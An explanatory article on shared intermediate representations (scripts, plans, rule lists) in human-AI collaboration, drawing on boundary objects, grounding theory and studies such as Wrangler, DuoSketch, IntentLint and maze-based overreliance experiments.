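# Shared Intermediate Representations for Human-AI Collaboration and Error Checking

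## What a shared intermediate representation is

A shared intermediate representation (shared representation, for short) is an artefact between a request and its result that people and AI systems can both read and change. Plans, program specifications, proof outlines and short scripts can all serve as one. An AI system can go straight from the request to the result, or it can first produce a shared representation for the person to inspect and correct before the work goes ahead. The name comes from compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler's intermediate representation is the form a program takes partway through that process. Most programmers never look at it, whereas a shared representation is useful only if somebody inspects it.

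Most of the AI systems in question are language models, like those behind ChatGPT. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to follow instructions. It can write code as readily as prose. The textbook chapter *Intro to HCI 20 Automation* uses "agent" for technology that can do things on its own. In current practice, an agent is usually a language model with access to tools, so it can open files, run the code it has written, read the output and continue for many steps. Each step can contain a decision that no person saw.

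### Three tests and one example

An artefact counts as a shared representation if it passes three tests.

1. Position: it lies between the request and the result.
2. Readability: both the person and the AI system can read it.
3. Effect: changing it changes the result.

Suppose a shop keeps a table of 1,000 customers, and the owner asks an AI system to remove the duplicates. The system writes one line of Python:

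```
customers = customers.drop_duplicates(subset="name")
```

The line keeps the first row with each name and deletes the rest. Suppose it deletes 40 rows, and one of them belonged to the second Maria Garcia, a different person who lives in a different city from the first.

The cleaned table has 960 rows and no repeated names. Nothing in it looks wrong, because the script deleted the row that would have revealed the mistake. Without the script, the owner would have to compare the table with the original 1,000 rows to find the mistake. In the script, the mistake is a single word, `name`, and anyone who knows that two people can share a name can spot it without opening the data.

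The owner can also fix the rule in the script. Changing it to `subset=["name", "email"]` keeps both Marias, but it also keeps both records of a customer who signed up twice with different email addresses. The script shows the rule, but not which rule is right or how many real people the bad rule would affect. To find that out, somebody still has to look at rows, for instance by asking for a list of every repeated name whose email addresses differ.

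The cleaned table fails the test of position. The owner can read and edit it, but it is the finished answer. If the owner had asked for one letter to every customer, the table would be a step towards the letters and would pass. An explanation written afterwards fails the test of effect. If the system deletes the rows by some other means and then reports that it matched customers by name and address, the owner can edit that report without changing the table. The report may also be false, and editing it would not reveal that. The numbers inside a language model fail the test of readability. They lie between the request and the result, and changing them changes the result, but nobody can read them in their raw form.

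Whether a text counts as a shared representation depends on whether the system uses it to produce the result. A script that the system runs is a shared representation, but an identical script is only an explanation if the system did the work another way and pasted the script into its reply as an illustration. The practical check is to edit the text and see whether the result changes.

*How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling* (He, Rezig and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people fare with and without such an artefact. In the study, 40 people with data-cleaning experience tidied two messy tables, each person using one of four tools: Excel, ChatGPT, Jupyter (a notebook for running code in small pieces) or OpenRefine (a program made for cleaning data). In the ChatGPT group, instructions, operations, results and explanations ran together in one conversation. When the AI's approach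 departed from what the person wanted, the lack of steps to inspect made the approach harder to understand and correct. Some of these participants still found ChatGPT's step-by-step summaries clear and felt confident in the cleaning the summaries described, though He and colleagues suspect this trust was misplaced.

OpenRefine keeps a readable history of operations, which a participant used to go back and undo a flawed step. An Excel user who could not get a replacement for missing values to work deleted every column with visible gaps. Still, no tool led to better finished tables than the others, and the study was too small for He and colleagues to draw statistical conclusions.

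### What people use them for

Shared representations do three jobs: they help the parties understand one another, they divide the work, and they expose errors.

The customer script does all three. It specifies what counts as a duplicate, which the request "Remove the duplicates" leaves open. Once the owner has read and accepted the rule, it becomes part of the common ground between the owner and the AI system, meaning what the parties to a task know and know that they share. The script divides the work sensibly. The AI system writes the syntax, the computer applies it to 1,000 rows, and the owner, who knows the customers, judges the rule. The script also reduces the time and effort a person needs to decide whether the work is right, since reading one line takes less effort than comparing two tables.

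An artefact can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose the system had offered a plan: load the table, remove duplicate customers, save the result. The plan passes every test, because the owner can read and change it and the system will follow it. But it is useless for finding the mistake, because it omits the decision that matters, which is what makes two rows the same customer. A 400-line script contains that decision, but the owner may never reach it. An artefact that passes the tests is a shared representation, but how much it helps depends on whether it contains the decisions that could go wrong, at a length and in a language that the person will read.

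### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists of science have described how people can work through a common object without agreeing about it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to work out which features of the environment limit where a species lives, so he needed specimens with exact records of place and habitat. Some came from amateur naturalists and trappers, who might know little ecological theory. Many of the people involved wanted to preserve California's nature, while others took part for money.

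Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for the specimens, field notes and maps that these groups shared. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. The collectors' maps of California looked like ordinary road maps and marked campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline of the state, filled in with shaded "life zones". The groups could work together without agreeing on which map was the real one. Star and Griesemer wrote, "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work."

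They distinguished four types, and said the list was not exhaustive:

- repositories, such as a museum collection from which each group takes what it needs
- ideal types, such as the concept of a species, which describes no single specimen exactly
- coincident boundaries, such as the two maps with one outline
- standardized forms, such as the sheet a collector filled in after obtaining an animal

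The form is closest to a plan or a script. It specified how to record an animal but not why, so an amateur could complete it without studying evolution, and a professional could analyse the completed forms. It passes the test of effect in the sense that the later ecological maps would have been worse if Grinnell had dropped habitat from the records.

Boundary objects and shared representations overlap but are not the same. The two maps could differ in meaning for decades without harm because collectors and biologists each worked on their own side. A mismatch in the customer script does harm, because if the owner takes "duplicate" to mean the same human being while the code compares names, the script removes real customers. Flexible meaning is also only part of the boundary object concept. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept*, objected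 that much of the later literature had concentrated on it at the expense of the rest of the model, including how the objects fit the needs of the work and how people move between a loose common version and a tailored local one.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship. To fix the ship's position, some crew members take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Hutchins argued that the whole system of people and instruments does the thinking, an idea researchers call distributed cognition. On this view, the chart is part of the calculation. The customer script is likewise where part of the decision gets made, so it is a sensible place to look for a mistake.

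In *Agency plus Automation*, Heer (2019) criticizes the long-standing focus on purely automated methods for neglecting systems that add to people's intellectual work instead of replacing it. Heer proposes building such systems around shared representations of tasks, together with models that predict what a person may want to do next. The three case studies are systems for cleaning data, exploring data and translating between languages.

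The proposal responds to weaknesses in both automation and manual work, which are listed in the slides for an earlier talk, *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018). Automated methods can be inaccurate, and people who rely on them can lose their expertise and stop engaging critically. People working by hand struggle with scale, make mistakes, are often unsure what they want, and give too much weight to whatever part of the problem is in front of them. The design question is then how to divide the work. A later version of the talk (Heer, 2021) traces that question to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. In 1960, Bar-Hillel thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable goal and proposed a partnership between a machine and a human editor. The decisive problem would be finding the best division of labour between them. Machine translation has since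 far exceeded Bar-Hillel's expectations, but the question of how to divide the work applies to any task that a machine does only partly well.

### Person and machine in Wrangler

Heer's data-cleaning system, Wrangler, shows one such division in detail. *Wrangler* (Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues, 2011) works through a file of US crime figures in which each state's numbers appear under a line such as "Reported crime in Alaska". An analyst wants the state names in their own column.

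The analyst selects the word "Alaska", and Wrangler returns a ranked list of operations that the selection might imply. The top suggestion is to extract the characters between positions 18 and 24. That rule works for Alaska but would turn Arizona into "Arizon", so the analyst also selects "Arizona". Wrangler now suggests extracting whatever comes after the word "in", and highlights in the table preview the effect. When the analyst accepts the suggestion, Wrangler adds it to a running list of steps, each described in short English phrases.

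That list is the shared representation. The analyst can edit or disable any step, and Wrangler reruns the script, updates the table and marks in red any later step that has stopped working. The analyst can also attach a note explaining the reason for a step and export the list as code to run on new files. Kandel and colleagues say that data cleaning should produce "an editable and auditable description of the data transformations applied" alongside the clean data.

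The machine turns a vague gesture into a short list of exact operations, and the person, who knows what the table is for, chooses among them. According to Heer, suggestions helped most with jobs that people found hard, such as writing extraction patterns and rearranging tables. People did better than the machine when it had little to infer from, as with arbitrary formulas. They welcomed suggestions that responded to something they had begun, but often ignored unprompted ones.

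In 2015 Heer, Hellerstein and Kandel, in *Predictive Interaction for Data Transformation*, named this exchange the guide/decide loop. The person guides the software by highlighting something, the software predicts what the person might want, and the person uses previews to decide. The paper also describes a prototype at Trifacta, the company that sold a descendant of Wrangler, in which the suggestions appeared as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns in which `\d+` means one or more digits. Even experienced programmers had trouble choosing between them quickly and accurately. Heer and colleagues concluded that the notation is better suited to writing than reading, and replaced it with a new pattern language that the software could translate back into regular expressions. The programmers knew regular expressions well, but choosing between suggestions required them to tell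 several similar ones apart at a glance, which is harder.

Kandel and colleagues compared Wrangler with Excel in a study of 12 graduate students and professionals who worked with data. Each participant used both tools to extract text, fill in missing values and rearrange a table, on data sets of at most 30 rows. The median time in Wrangler was at most half that in Excel on every task. The difference was statistically significant for extracting text and filling in missing values. On the rearranging task, it was significant only among the eight participants with more Excel experience, and people who did not understand the operation they needed got stuck in either tool. These results cover speed on small tables and do not show whether participants caught more mistakes.

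The study gives some reason for doubt, because some participants did not read the written descriptions, even though these were in plain English and every parameter could be changed. Participants found the previews more useful, and those with little programming experience relied on them almost entirely. "I just look at the picture," said one. But a preview covers only the data on the screen. Two extraction rules can pick out identical text from today's file and different text from next month's, and only the description shows how the rules differ.

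Wrangler contains no language model; its makers wrote the rules behind its suggestions by hand. A current model can write the same script from a one-sentence instruction, so the person has less to specify but still makes the decisions. Users' experience with Heer's second system, Voyager, gives some idea of how this can feel. Voyager recommends charts related to the one a person is looking at by generating variations on a short written specification of that chart. Heer reports that people saw over four times as many combinations of variables as with existing tools, and interacted with over twice as many. One user praised the recommendations but also worried: "it's also spoiling that I start thinking less."

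## How people and AI systems come to read an artefact the same way

Two people in Singapore designing a commuter service agreed to put a hub at every second bus stop, so that each hub would also serve the stops on either side. One of them drew the hubs and the lettered stops, then gave the diagram to an AI system to turn into a presentable picture with a title. The system proposed hubs at all 143 of the city's metro stations. It had the whole diagram, but the designers had mentioned the rule for placing hubs only in conversation.

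The case comes from *DuoSketch* (2026), by Shi, Quek and colleagues. The designers and the system had the same drawing, but it left out the designers' rule, which they remembered and the system had to guess. Code can also be read in different ways, as the two readings of "duplicate" in the customer script showed. Sharing a representation settles which object the parties are working on, but they still have to find out whether they read it the same way.

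### Grounding

People face this problem whenever they talk. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, begin by observing that saying something is not enough to get it understood. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara repeats "have a car?", Alan says yes, and she then answers no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until this exchange established that Barbara had understood it.

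Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Once the speaker registers that evidence, the contribution becomes part of their common ground. The speaker and listener reach this point through grounding, an exchange of questions, confirmations and repairs. Grounding can stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

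Silence is poor evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood may not know it. People therefore look for positive signs: an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits what came before. The next turn usually reveals the most. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where. Chico was paying attention, so only his reply shows that he misunderstood.

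A language model can reply "Understood" as easily after misreading an artefact as after reading it correctly. A restatement, a worked case or an edit to the artefact is better evidence of understanding, because it commits the system to one reading.

Giving evidence of understanding takes effort, and people try to keep the combined effort of both sides low. They often start with a rough description and fix it together, which can take less work than composing a perfect one. How much evidence they want depends on what is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway, it matters less whether the other got the time right.

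The medium affects how easily people can show that they have understood each other. Face to face, a listener can nod without interrupting. In a text chat, every confirmation has to be a message, though both parties can reread the conversation and revise a message before sending it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments on what changes when people can also see the work. In a bicycle-repair task, people did better side by side than over an audio or video link, and adding video to the audio made no significant difference. A view of the work area is often more useful than a view of the other person's face.

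A shared written record can also help people remember points they would otherwise not confirm with one another. In an experiment on planning the layout of a bank, such a record helped participants remember the arguments for their solutions, but made no significant difference to how well they remembered the solutions themselves. Participants without the record had apparently confirmed the solutions with one another but accepted the arguments unless someone objected.

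The commuter-hub case contains one full cycle of grounding:

1. Proposal: the designers present the diagram and ask for a picture and a title.
2. Evidence: the system replies with hubs at metro stations, which reveals how it has read the diagram.
3. Detection: the designers compare the reply with what they meant and find that the coverage rule is missing.
4. Repair: they explain what the letters stand for, which stops face each other, and that each hub covers one stop before it and one after.

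The system then replied that hub B covers stops A, B and C. This was better evidence than repeating the rule because the designers could check it against the diagram. Even the first reply, though wrong, was useful because it was specific enough for the designers to see the error. If the system had returned only an attractive drawing of a hub, the designers might have accepted it and carried the misreading into the next step.

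### How often language models ask and confirm

The system in this case asked no questions before it answered, which was typical of earlier language models. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They counted three kinds of grounding act in the model's messages and the human originals: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

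On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of messages and asked for clarification in 3%. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, asked a follow-up question in 11% and never asked for clarification. The gap varied by setting. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, but rarely at the same points.

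Shaikh and colleagues partly blame preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Their evidence for this is mixed. They compared two versions of Mistral, an open model, and the one with preference training asked somewhat fewer follow-up questions but gave more acknowledgements. Changing the prompt raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions to 42%, well above the human rate, but its few clarifying questions still did not come where people had asked theirs. A system that asks more questions may therefore still not ask the ones that would expose a misreading.

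Those models date from 2023. Some newer products do ask clarifying questions before they start, such as Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, which Poelitz and colleagues mention. Their own benchmark measures more than the number of questions asked, because success in it depends on whether the partners understand each other.

The benchmark is a two-player puzzle. The Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks, and the Worker has to recreate it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar, guided only by typed messages. The same pieces recur over four puzzles, so a pair can settle on short names for them. Forty people played with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message.

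Pairs with this shared view got the pattern exactly right significantly more often than pairs without it. In earlier studies of human pairs, people who could not see each other's work made up for it by talking more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with or without the shared view. When the AI was the Worker, both sides asked for clarification and made repairs less often without it. Neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles.

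Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking questions because asking didn't help. In the chat logs, one person placed a piece and asked whether it was right, but GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Some people adapted by using the ID numbers GPT-4.1 had introduced for the pieces, which were unambiguous but hard to remember.

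The study included no human pairs, put only ten people in each combination of role and view, and tested a single model that is now well behind the best. It is therefore weak evidence of how well current systems ask and confirm. The benefit of the shared view is more likely to last, because the Helper can see a wrong piece on the board and point it out without anybody having to ask a good question.

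### Who does the repairing

If a system neither asks nor notices, the person has to do all the repairing. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, propose judging collaboration by who carries this burden. They borrow the term "collaboration gap" from research on AI models that do well alone and worse when they have to work with a partner. Their own material is 16 interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology organisations, from which they distinguish three arrangements:

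- One-shot assistance: the person makes a request and corrects the output afterwards. This is adequate for a summary or routine code.
- Weak collaboration: the two go back and forth, but the person has to work out what went wrong and supply the missing assumptions.
- Grounded collaboration: the system helps bring assumptions and mismatches into view, so the person no longer has to find them all.

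A long conversation is therefore not evidence of common ground. The commuter-hub exchange counts as weak collaboration, even though it looks like teamwork, because the designers did both the detecting and the explaining. People may also be less willing to do this work for an AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

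As remedies, the practitioners narrowed the task, fixed the output format, asked the system to restate its assumptions or summarise where the task stood, and set up ways to revise and roll back. A list of restated assumptions can become a shared representation if the system then works from the corrected version. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure whether these remedies saved time or prevented errors.

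### Misreadings inside a shared workspace

Restating assumptions helps only if the wrong one is among them. In a shared workspace, the wrong assumption can be about who made a change, what a missing element means, or why a colleague wrote a piece of code.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, put an AI agent into Figma, a program in which designers lay out web pages on a shared canvas. Ten professional designers watched the agent build a page one step at a time, and most wanted to join in. After each step, the agent compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had fulfilled its plan. But it did not track who had changed what, so it sometimes undid or misinterpreted the designers' edits. The designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent worked.

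The purpose of an edit can be unclear even when the system can identify who made it. A designer who widens the gap between two buttons may be correcting the agent, demonstrating a spacing to use everywhere, or doing a separate task. The second version of the agent, CLEO, records its own actions and the designer's separately. It changes its plan only if the designer's actions conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction.

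Another ten designers then worked with CLEO over 214 turns, each a request and the work that followed. In 31.8% of turns, they worked on the design alongside the agent or used its unfinished output. Son and colleagues did not test the two versions against each other or count how often CLEO interpreted an edit correctly. Designers do seem willing to step in mid-task when a system allows it.

In the DuoSketch study, problems often arose because information was missing from the canvas. Twelve pairs developed a product for commuters, using a shared canvas, a live transcript of their conversation and a separate chatbot for each person. Shi and colleagues divided the joint work into 36 records, one for each pair in each of three phases. In 13 of the records, involving eight pairs, a chatbot's response left out or misrepresented something the pair had agreed on.

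One pair designed a water bottle with solar-powered filtration, then replaced the solar panels with a charging port to save weight. When one of them asked a chatbot to refine the new sketch, it put the panels back. The old design was still in its chat history, and a missing panel can mean either that the designers rejected it or that they have not drawn it yet. The chatbot removed the panels once the designer wrote that the pair had decided to drop them.

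Written instructions also caused problems. One participant selected a set of sketches and notes and typed "Combine everything", meaning that the chatbot should merge two functions into one product. The chatbot instead arranged the material into the story of a commuter's journey. The same pair later asked repeatedly for a physical travel card, but the chatbot kept showing a card on a phone. The chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025. A stronger model might have managed the travel card, but it would still have needed someone to tell it what the pair had agreed aloud. One participant wished that the AI "could also ask questions back".

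Data analysts often share a notebook, a file that holds code and its results. The notebook records what a colleague did but often not why, so an AI assistant can easily write code that contradicts an earlier decision. *IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) adds a second shared representation to the notebook, a list of rules about how the team handles its data and analysis. Each rule has an author, a severity level, a plain-language description, a condition for when it applies, and a note of what prompted it.

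When an analyst types a request to the assistant, IntentLint infers what the analyst is trying to do and proposes a rule to record it, which the analyst can edit, accept or reject. It also checks the request against the existing rules and warns of possible conflicts, so the analyst can correct a misunderstanding before the assistant writes any code. For example, if the analyst asks for a correlation analysis of "all the variables", IntentLint warns that the phrase is ambiguous and suggests specific variables.

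Sixteen analysts tried both IntentLint and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They revised their requests more often with IntentLint (75 times, compared with 40 for Copilot) and edited the code directly less often (18 times, compared with 33). The language model that applied the rules mostly matched two human judges in identifying when a rule was relevant. It also produced false alarms, for instance when two unrelated pieces of code used the same variable name.

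Feng and colleagues tested the experience of using IntentLint, not the quality of the analyses. The analysts worked with code and comments that the researchers had prepared in advance, rather than with live colleagues. One participant felt able to trust the generated code "by just looking at these panels and warnings". That confidence could lead to overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. IntentLint can only warn about conflicts with rules on its list, and a colleague's most important assumption may not be on it.

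### When the parties have to agree

Feng and colleagues call their rules boundary objects, Star and Griesemer's term for things that groups can share without agreeing on what they mean. The term fits the analysts, who may value the same rule for different reasons, better than it fits the automatic checker. If someone writes a rule to stop analysts from overwriting a colleague's variable, but the checker applies it to any repeated name, the next analyst who reuses a name harmlessly gets a false alarm.

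The idea that work can proceed without agreement is compatible with Clark and Brennan's view that all collective action rests on common ground, because they ask only for enough understanding to serve the current purpose. Collectors and biologists at the Berkeley museum needed little shared understanding, because they had to agree on how to fill in a form but not on why.

When a person and an AI system each do their own part of the work, they need to agree closely only on what passes between them. When one carries out the other's wishes, they need common ground on every point that could make the result wrong. The designers of the commuter hubs could have left the colour and shape to the AI system, but not the coverage rule. In 31.3% of the turns in the CLEO study, the designer left the agent to its task, and the two had to agree only on what the task was. When both edit the same button, they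 also have to agree on what each edit is for.

Loose agreement can be useful in itself. *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that turns recordings of group discussions into concept maps and written assessments of how well each group collaborated. Teachers and students browse these artefacts, and an AI agent searches them to answer questions. Four raters with backgrounds in education gave the agent's answers an average of 4.24 out of 5 when it could use the artefacts, and 3.67 when it had only the transcripts. Factual accuracy did not differ significantly.

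Xie and colleagues claim common ground only in the practical sense that people and the agent can refer to the same objects. They did not test whether people and the agent read the maps and assessments the same way, and even specialists can disagree about what such an assessment measures. When education researchers scored how well the members' working styles fitted together, their scores agreed no better than chance. Such low agreement may be tolerable if a teacher uses the score to start a conversation and can look up the transcript behind it, but it would be a serious problem if a school used the score for grades.

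Whether a language model can have common ground with anyone is also debatable. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can start using its partner's words without any shared plan behind them, and that it may make no sense to expect mutual beliefs between people and models. A person can still test whether the system reads an artefact as intended without settling that question. The best test is a case where two readings would give different results. For example, the owner of the customer table could ask the system what the script will do with two Maria Garcias who have different email addresses, to learn how it understands the rule, and then run the script on those two rows to see what it does.

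## When an artefact makes errors cheaper to find

Even a quick test, like running the customer script on two rows, takes some effort, and people often decide that checking is not worth it. In a blog post, the academic Lindberg describes asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a literature review and receiving roughly a hundred pages about half an hour later. Lindberg skimmed them and moved on, despite regularly telling students not to accept work they have not read. In Lindberg's view, validating that much material from an agent takes so much effort that accepting it becomes a rational choice rather than a lazy one.

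A shared representation can reduce the time and effort a person needs to decide whether a piece of work is right, but it can also leave out what the person needs to see.

### The decision to check

A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the work contains an error
- d is the chance that the check catches the error, if there is one
- L is the loss the error would cause if nobody caught it
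- c is the checking cost, in the same units as L.

The left-hand side is the average loss the check prevents. Suppose one output in ten contains an error (p = 0.1) and an uncaught error causes an hour of rework (L = 60 minutes). These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

| What the person reads | d | Value of the check (p × d × L) | c | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.8 | 4.8 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
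| A good artefact | 0.8 | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| An artefact that shows too little | 0.3 | 1.8 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

The three-step plan for the customer table shows too little in this sense: it takes seconds to read, but d is close to zero.

The stakes matter as much as the artefact. If the error would waste a working day of 480 minutes, the check is worth 38.4 minutes, and even the slow reading of the raw output is worthwhile. A more reliable AI system has the opposite effect. If only one output in fifty contains an error, the check is worth just under a minute, and the two-minute reading is no longer worthwhile. As AI systems improve, people therefore have less reason to check routine work, unless checking also gets faster.

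The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a reader "corrects" work that was right. If that happened with 5% of sound outputs and wasted 20 minutes each time, it would add 0.9 minutes to the average time per check. The formula also describes what a person should do given the true values, but people act on guesses, which can lead to overreliance. Someone who thinks errors are rarer than they are will skip worthwhile checks, and someone who thinks a neat summary shows everything may read it, find nothing wrong, and stop looking.

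People's accounts of their own habits roughly fit the formula. In interviews reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% selectively, and 11% never. Their decisions depended on how risky it seemed to rely on the answer and how much was at stake, which correspond to p and L. Developers who supervise coding agents also check selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 of them, who described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

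Checking is also only part of the work of using AI. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) points out that a tool saves time only if prompting it, verifying its output and repairing the mistakes together take less time than the old way of working. Faster checking can still leave the user worse off if the prompts take too long to write.

### Cheap and costly checks in a maze

Most experiments on checking use explanations that people can read but not change. These explanations fail the test of effect, so they are not shared representations, but readers still have to decide whether to check them.

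By the early 2020s, researchers had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI, and some blamed biases built into human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed instead that people gained little by checking the explanations, because in many of the earlier tasks checking took about as much work as doing the task alone. They predicted that people would use an explanation if it made checking much less work than doing the task.

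Five experiments tested this with 731 people recruited online. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to identify the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the mistake.

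The first experiment varied the size of the maze. On small and medium grids (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance, which Vasconcelos and colleagues measured as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. On the large grid (50 by 50), the route reduced overreliance. Solving a large maze alone is slow, but following the highlighted route through it is fairly quick.

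The second experiment changed the form of the explanation. Some people received the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, so they had to trace it themselves instead of seeing it highlighted. On medium and large mazes, overreliance was higher with the written directions than with the highlighting. In an exploratory analysis, the directions did no better at reducing overreliance than a suggestion without an explanation.

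Another version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This was a small exploratory test, and the colouring worked only because the software had already detected where the AI broke the rules. Such software could reject the wrong answer without a person checking it.

In the fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants chose between a fixed payment for working with only the suggestion and a smaller payment for working with an explanation as well. They gave up more money for explanations that highlighted the route than for written ones, and more on medium mazes than on small ones.

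Together, these results are good evidence that people respond to L and c when they decide whether to check. The AI was simulated, so the findings do not depend on how good AI was in 2022. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the simulated AI's explanations always showed its mistakes accurately, whereas a plan or report may not contain the mistake at all.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

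*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer, and that an account of how the AI reached its answer is usually not enough.

The highlighted maze route resembles what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check even though it was slow to find. Highlights are less helpful when an AI decides whether a film review is positive and marks the phrases that influenced it. It might highlight praise for the special effects in a review that ends in disappointment. The phrases are real and the reasoning looks sensible, but the answer is wrong, and the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out. Highlighting works better for a question like where Albert Einstein was born, because a single sentence giving Ulm as his birthplace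 is enough to confirm the answer if the source is trustworthy.

Even a maze route lets people check only some answers. If the route passes through a wall, the AI's argument is bad, but there may still be a legal route to the same exit. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them would not be enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, if a plan presents only one option, the reader can check that the option is workable, but not that it is the best.

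Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experimental comparisons from earlier research. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that a human-AI team does better than either the person or the AI alone. They judged that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of the comparisons. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three the team did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, they judged that the explanation did enable verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

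The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, in studies whose results were already public. Knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to judge it verifiable. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance.

Fok and Weld also question how researchers measure overreliance. The usual method counts reliance as appropriate when a person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, which nobody can know in advance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person accepts an AI answer that turns out to be wrong, the usual method counts this as a failure, although accepting it was sensible. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. By the same logic, skipping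 a ten-minute check worth 4.8 minutes is reasonable, even when it lets an error through.

### Making people think before they accept advice

An easy check only helps if people carry it out. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to engage with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

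A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its advice appeared immediately, with a list of ingredients it had recognised and figures for possible replacements. In the forcing designs, people had to ask for the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could discover this by comparing its list with the photograph, but most seem not to have. On these questions, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 8% with the ordinary designs, and 27% with the forcing designs. Forcing reduced the share of people who followed the AI in choosing the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

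The forcing designs helped, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people would still have done better without the AI. Across all questions, people did better with either kind of design than alone, and neither design beat the other. They picked the right ingredient 42% of the time alone, 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it less convenient to rely on the AI. Accepting advice is normally the quickest option, but someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses less by using the time to think. People also dislike the extra effort. Those who most trusted and liked the design they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped both people who enjoy demanding thought and people who enjoy it less to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only those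 who enjoy it more became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Such studies simulated systems that made simple, frequent mistakes. Today's language models make fewer mistakes on similar tasks and present their answers more fluently, but neither change gives people more reason to check the answers closely.

### Tidy artefacts and misplaced trust

A neat artefact can also make people think somebody has already done the checking. If so, it raises their trust without making them better at finding errors. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence both for and against this worry.

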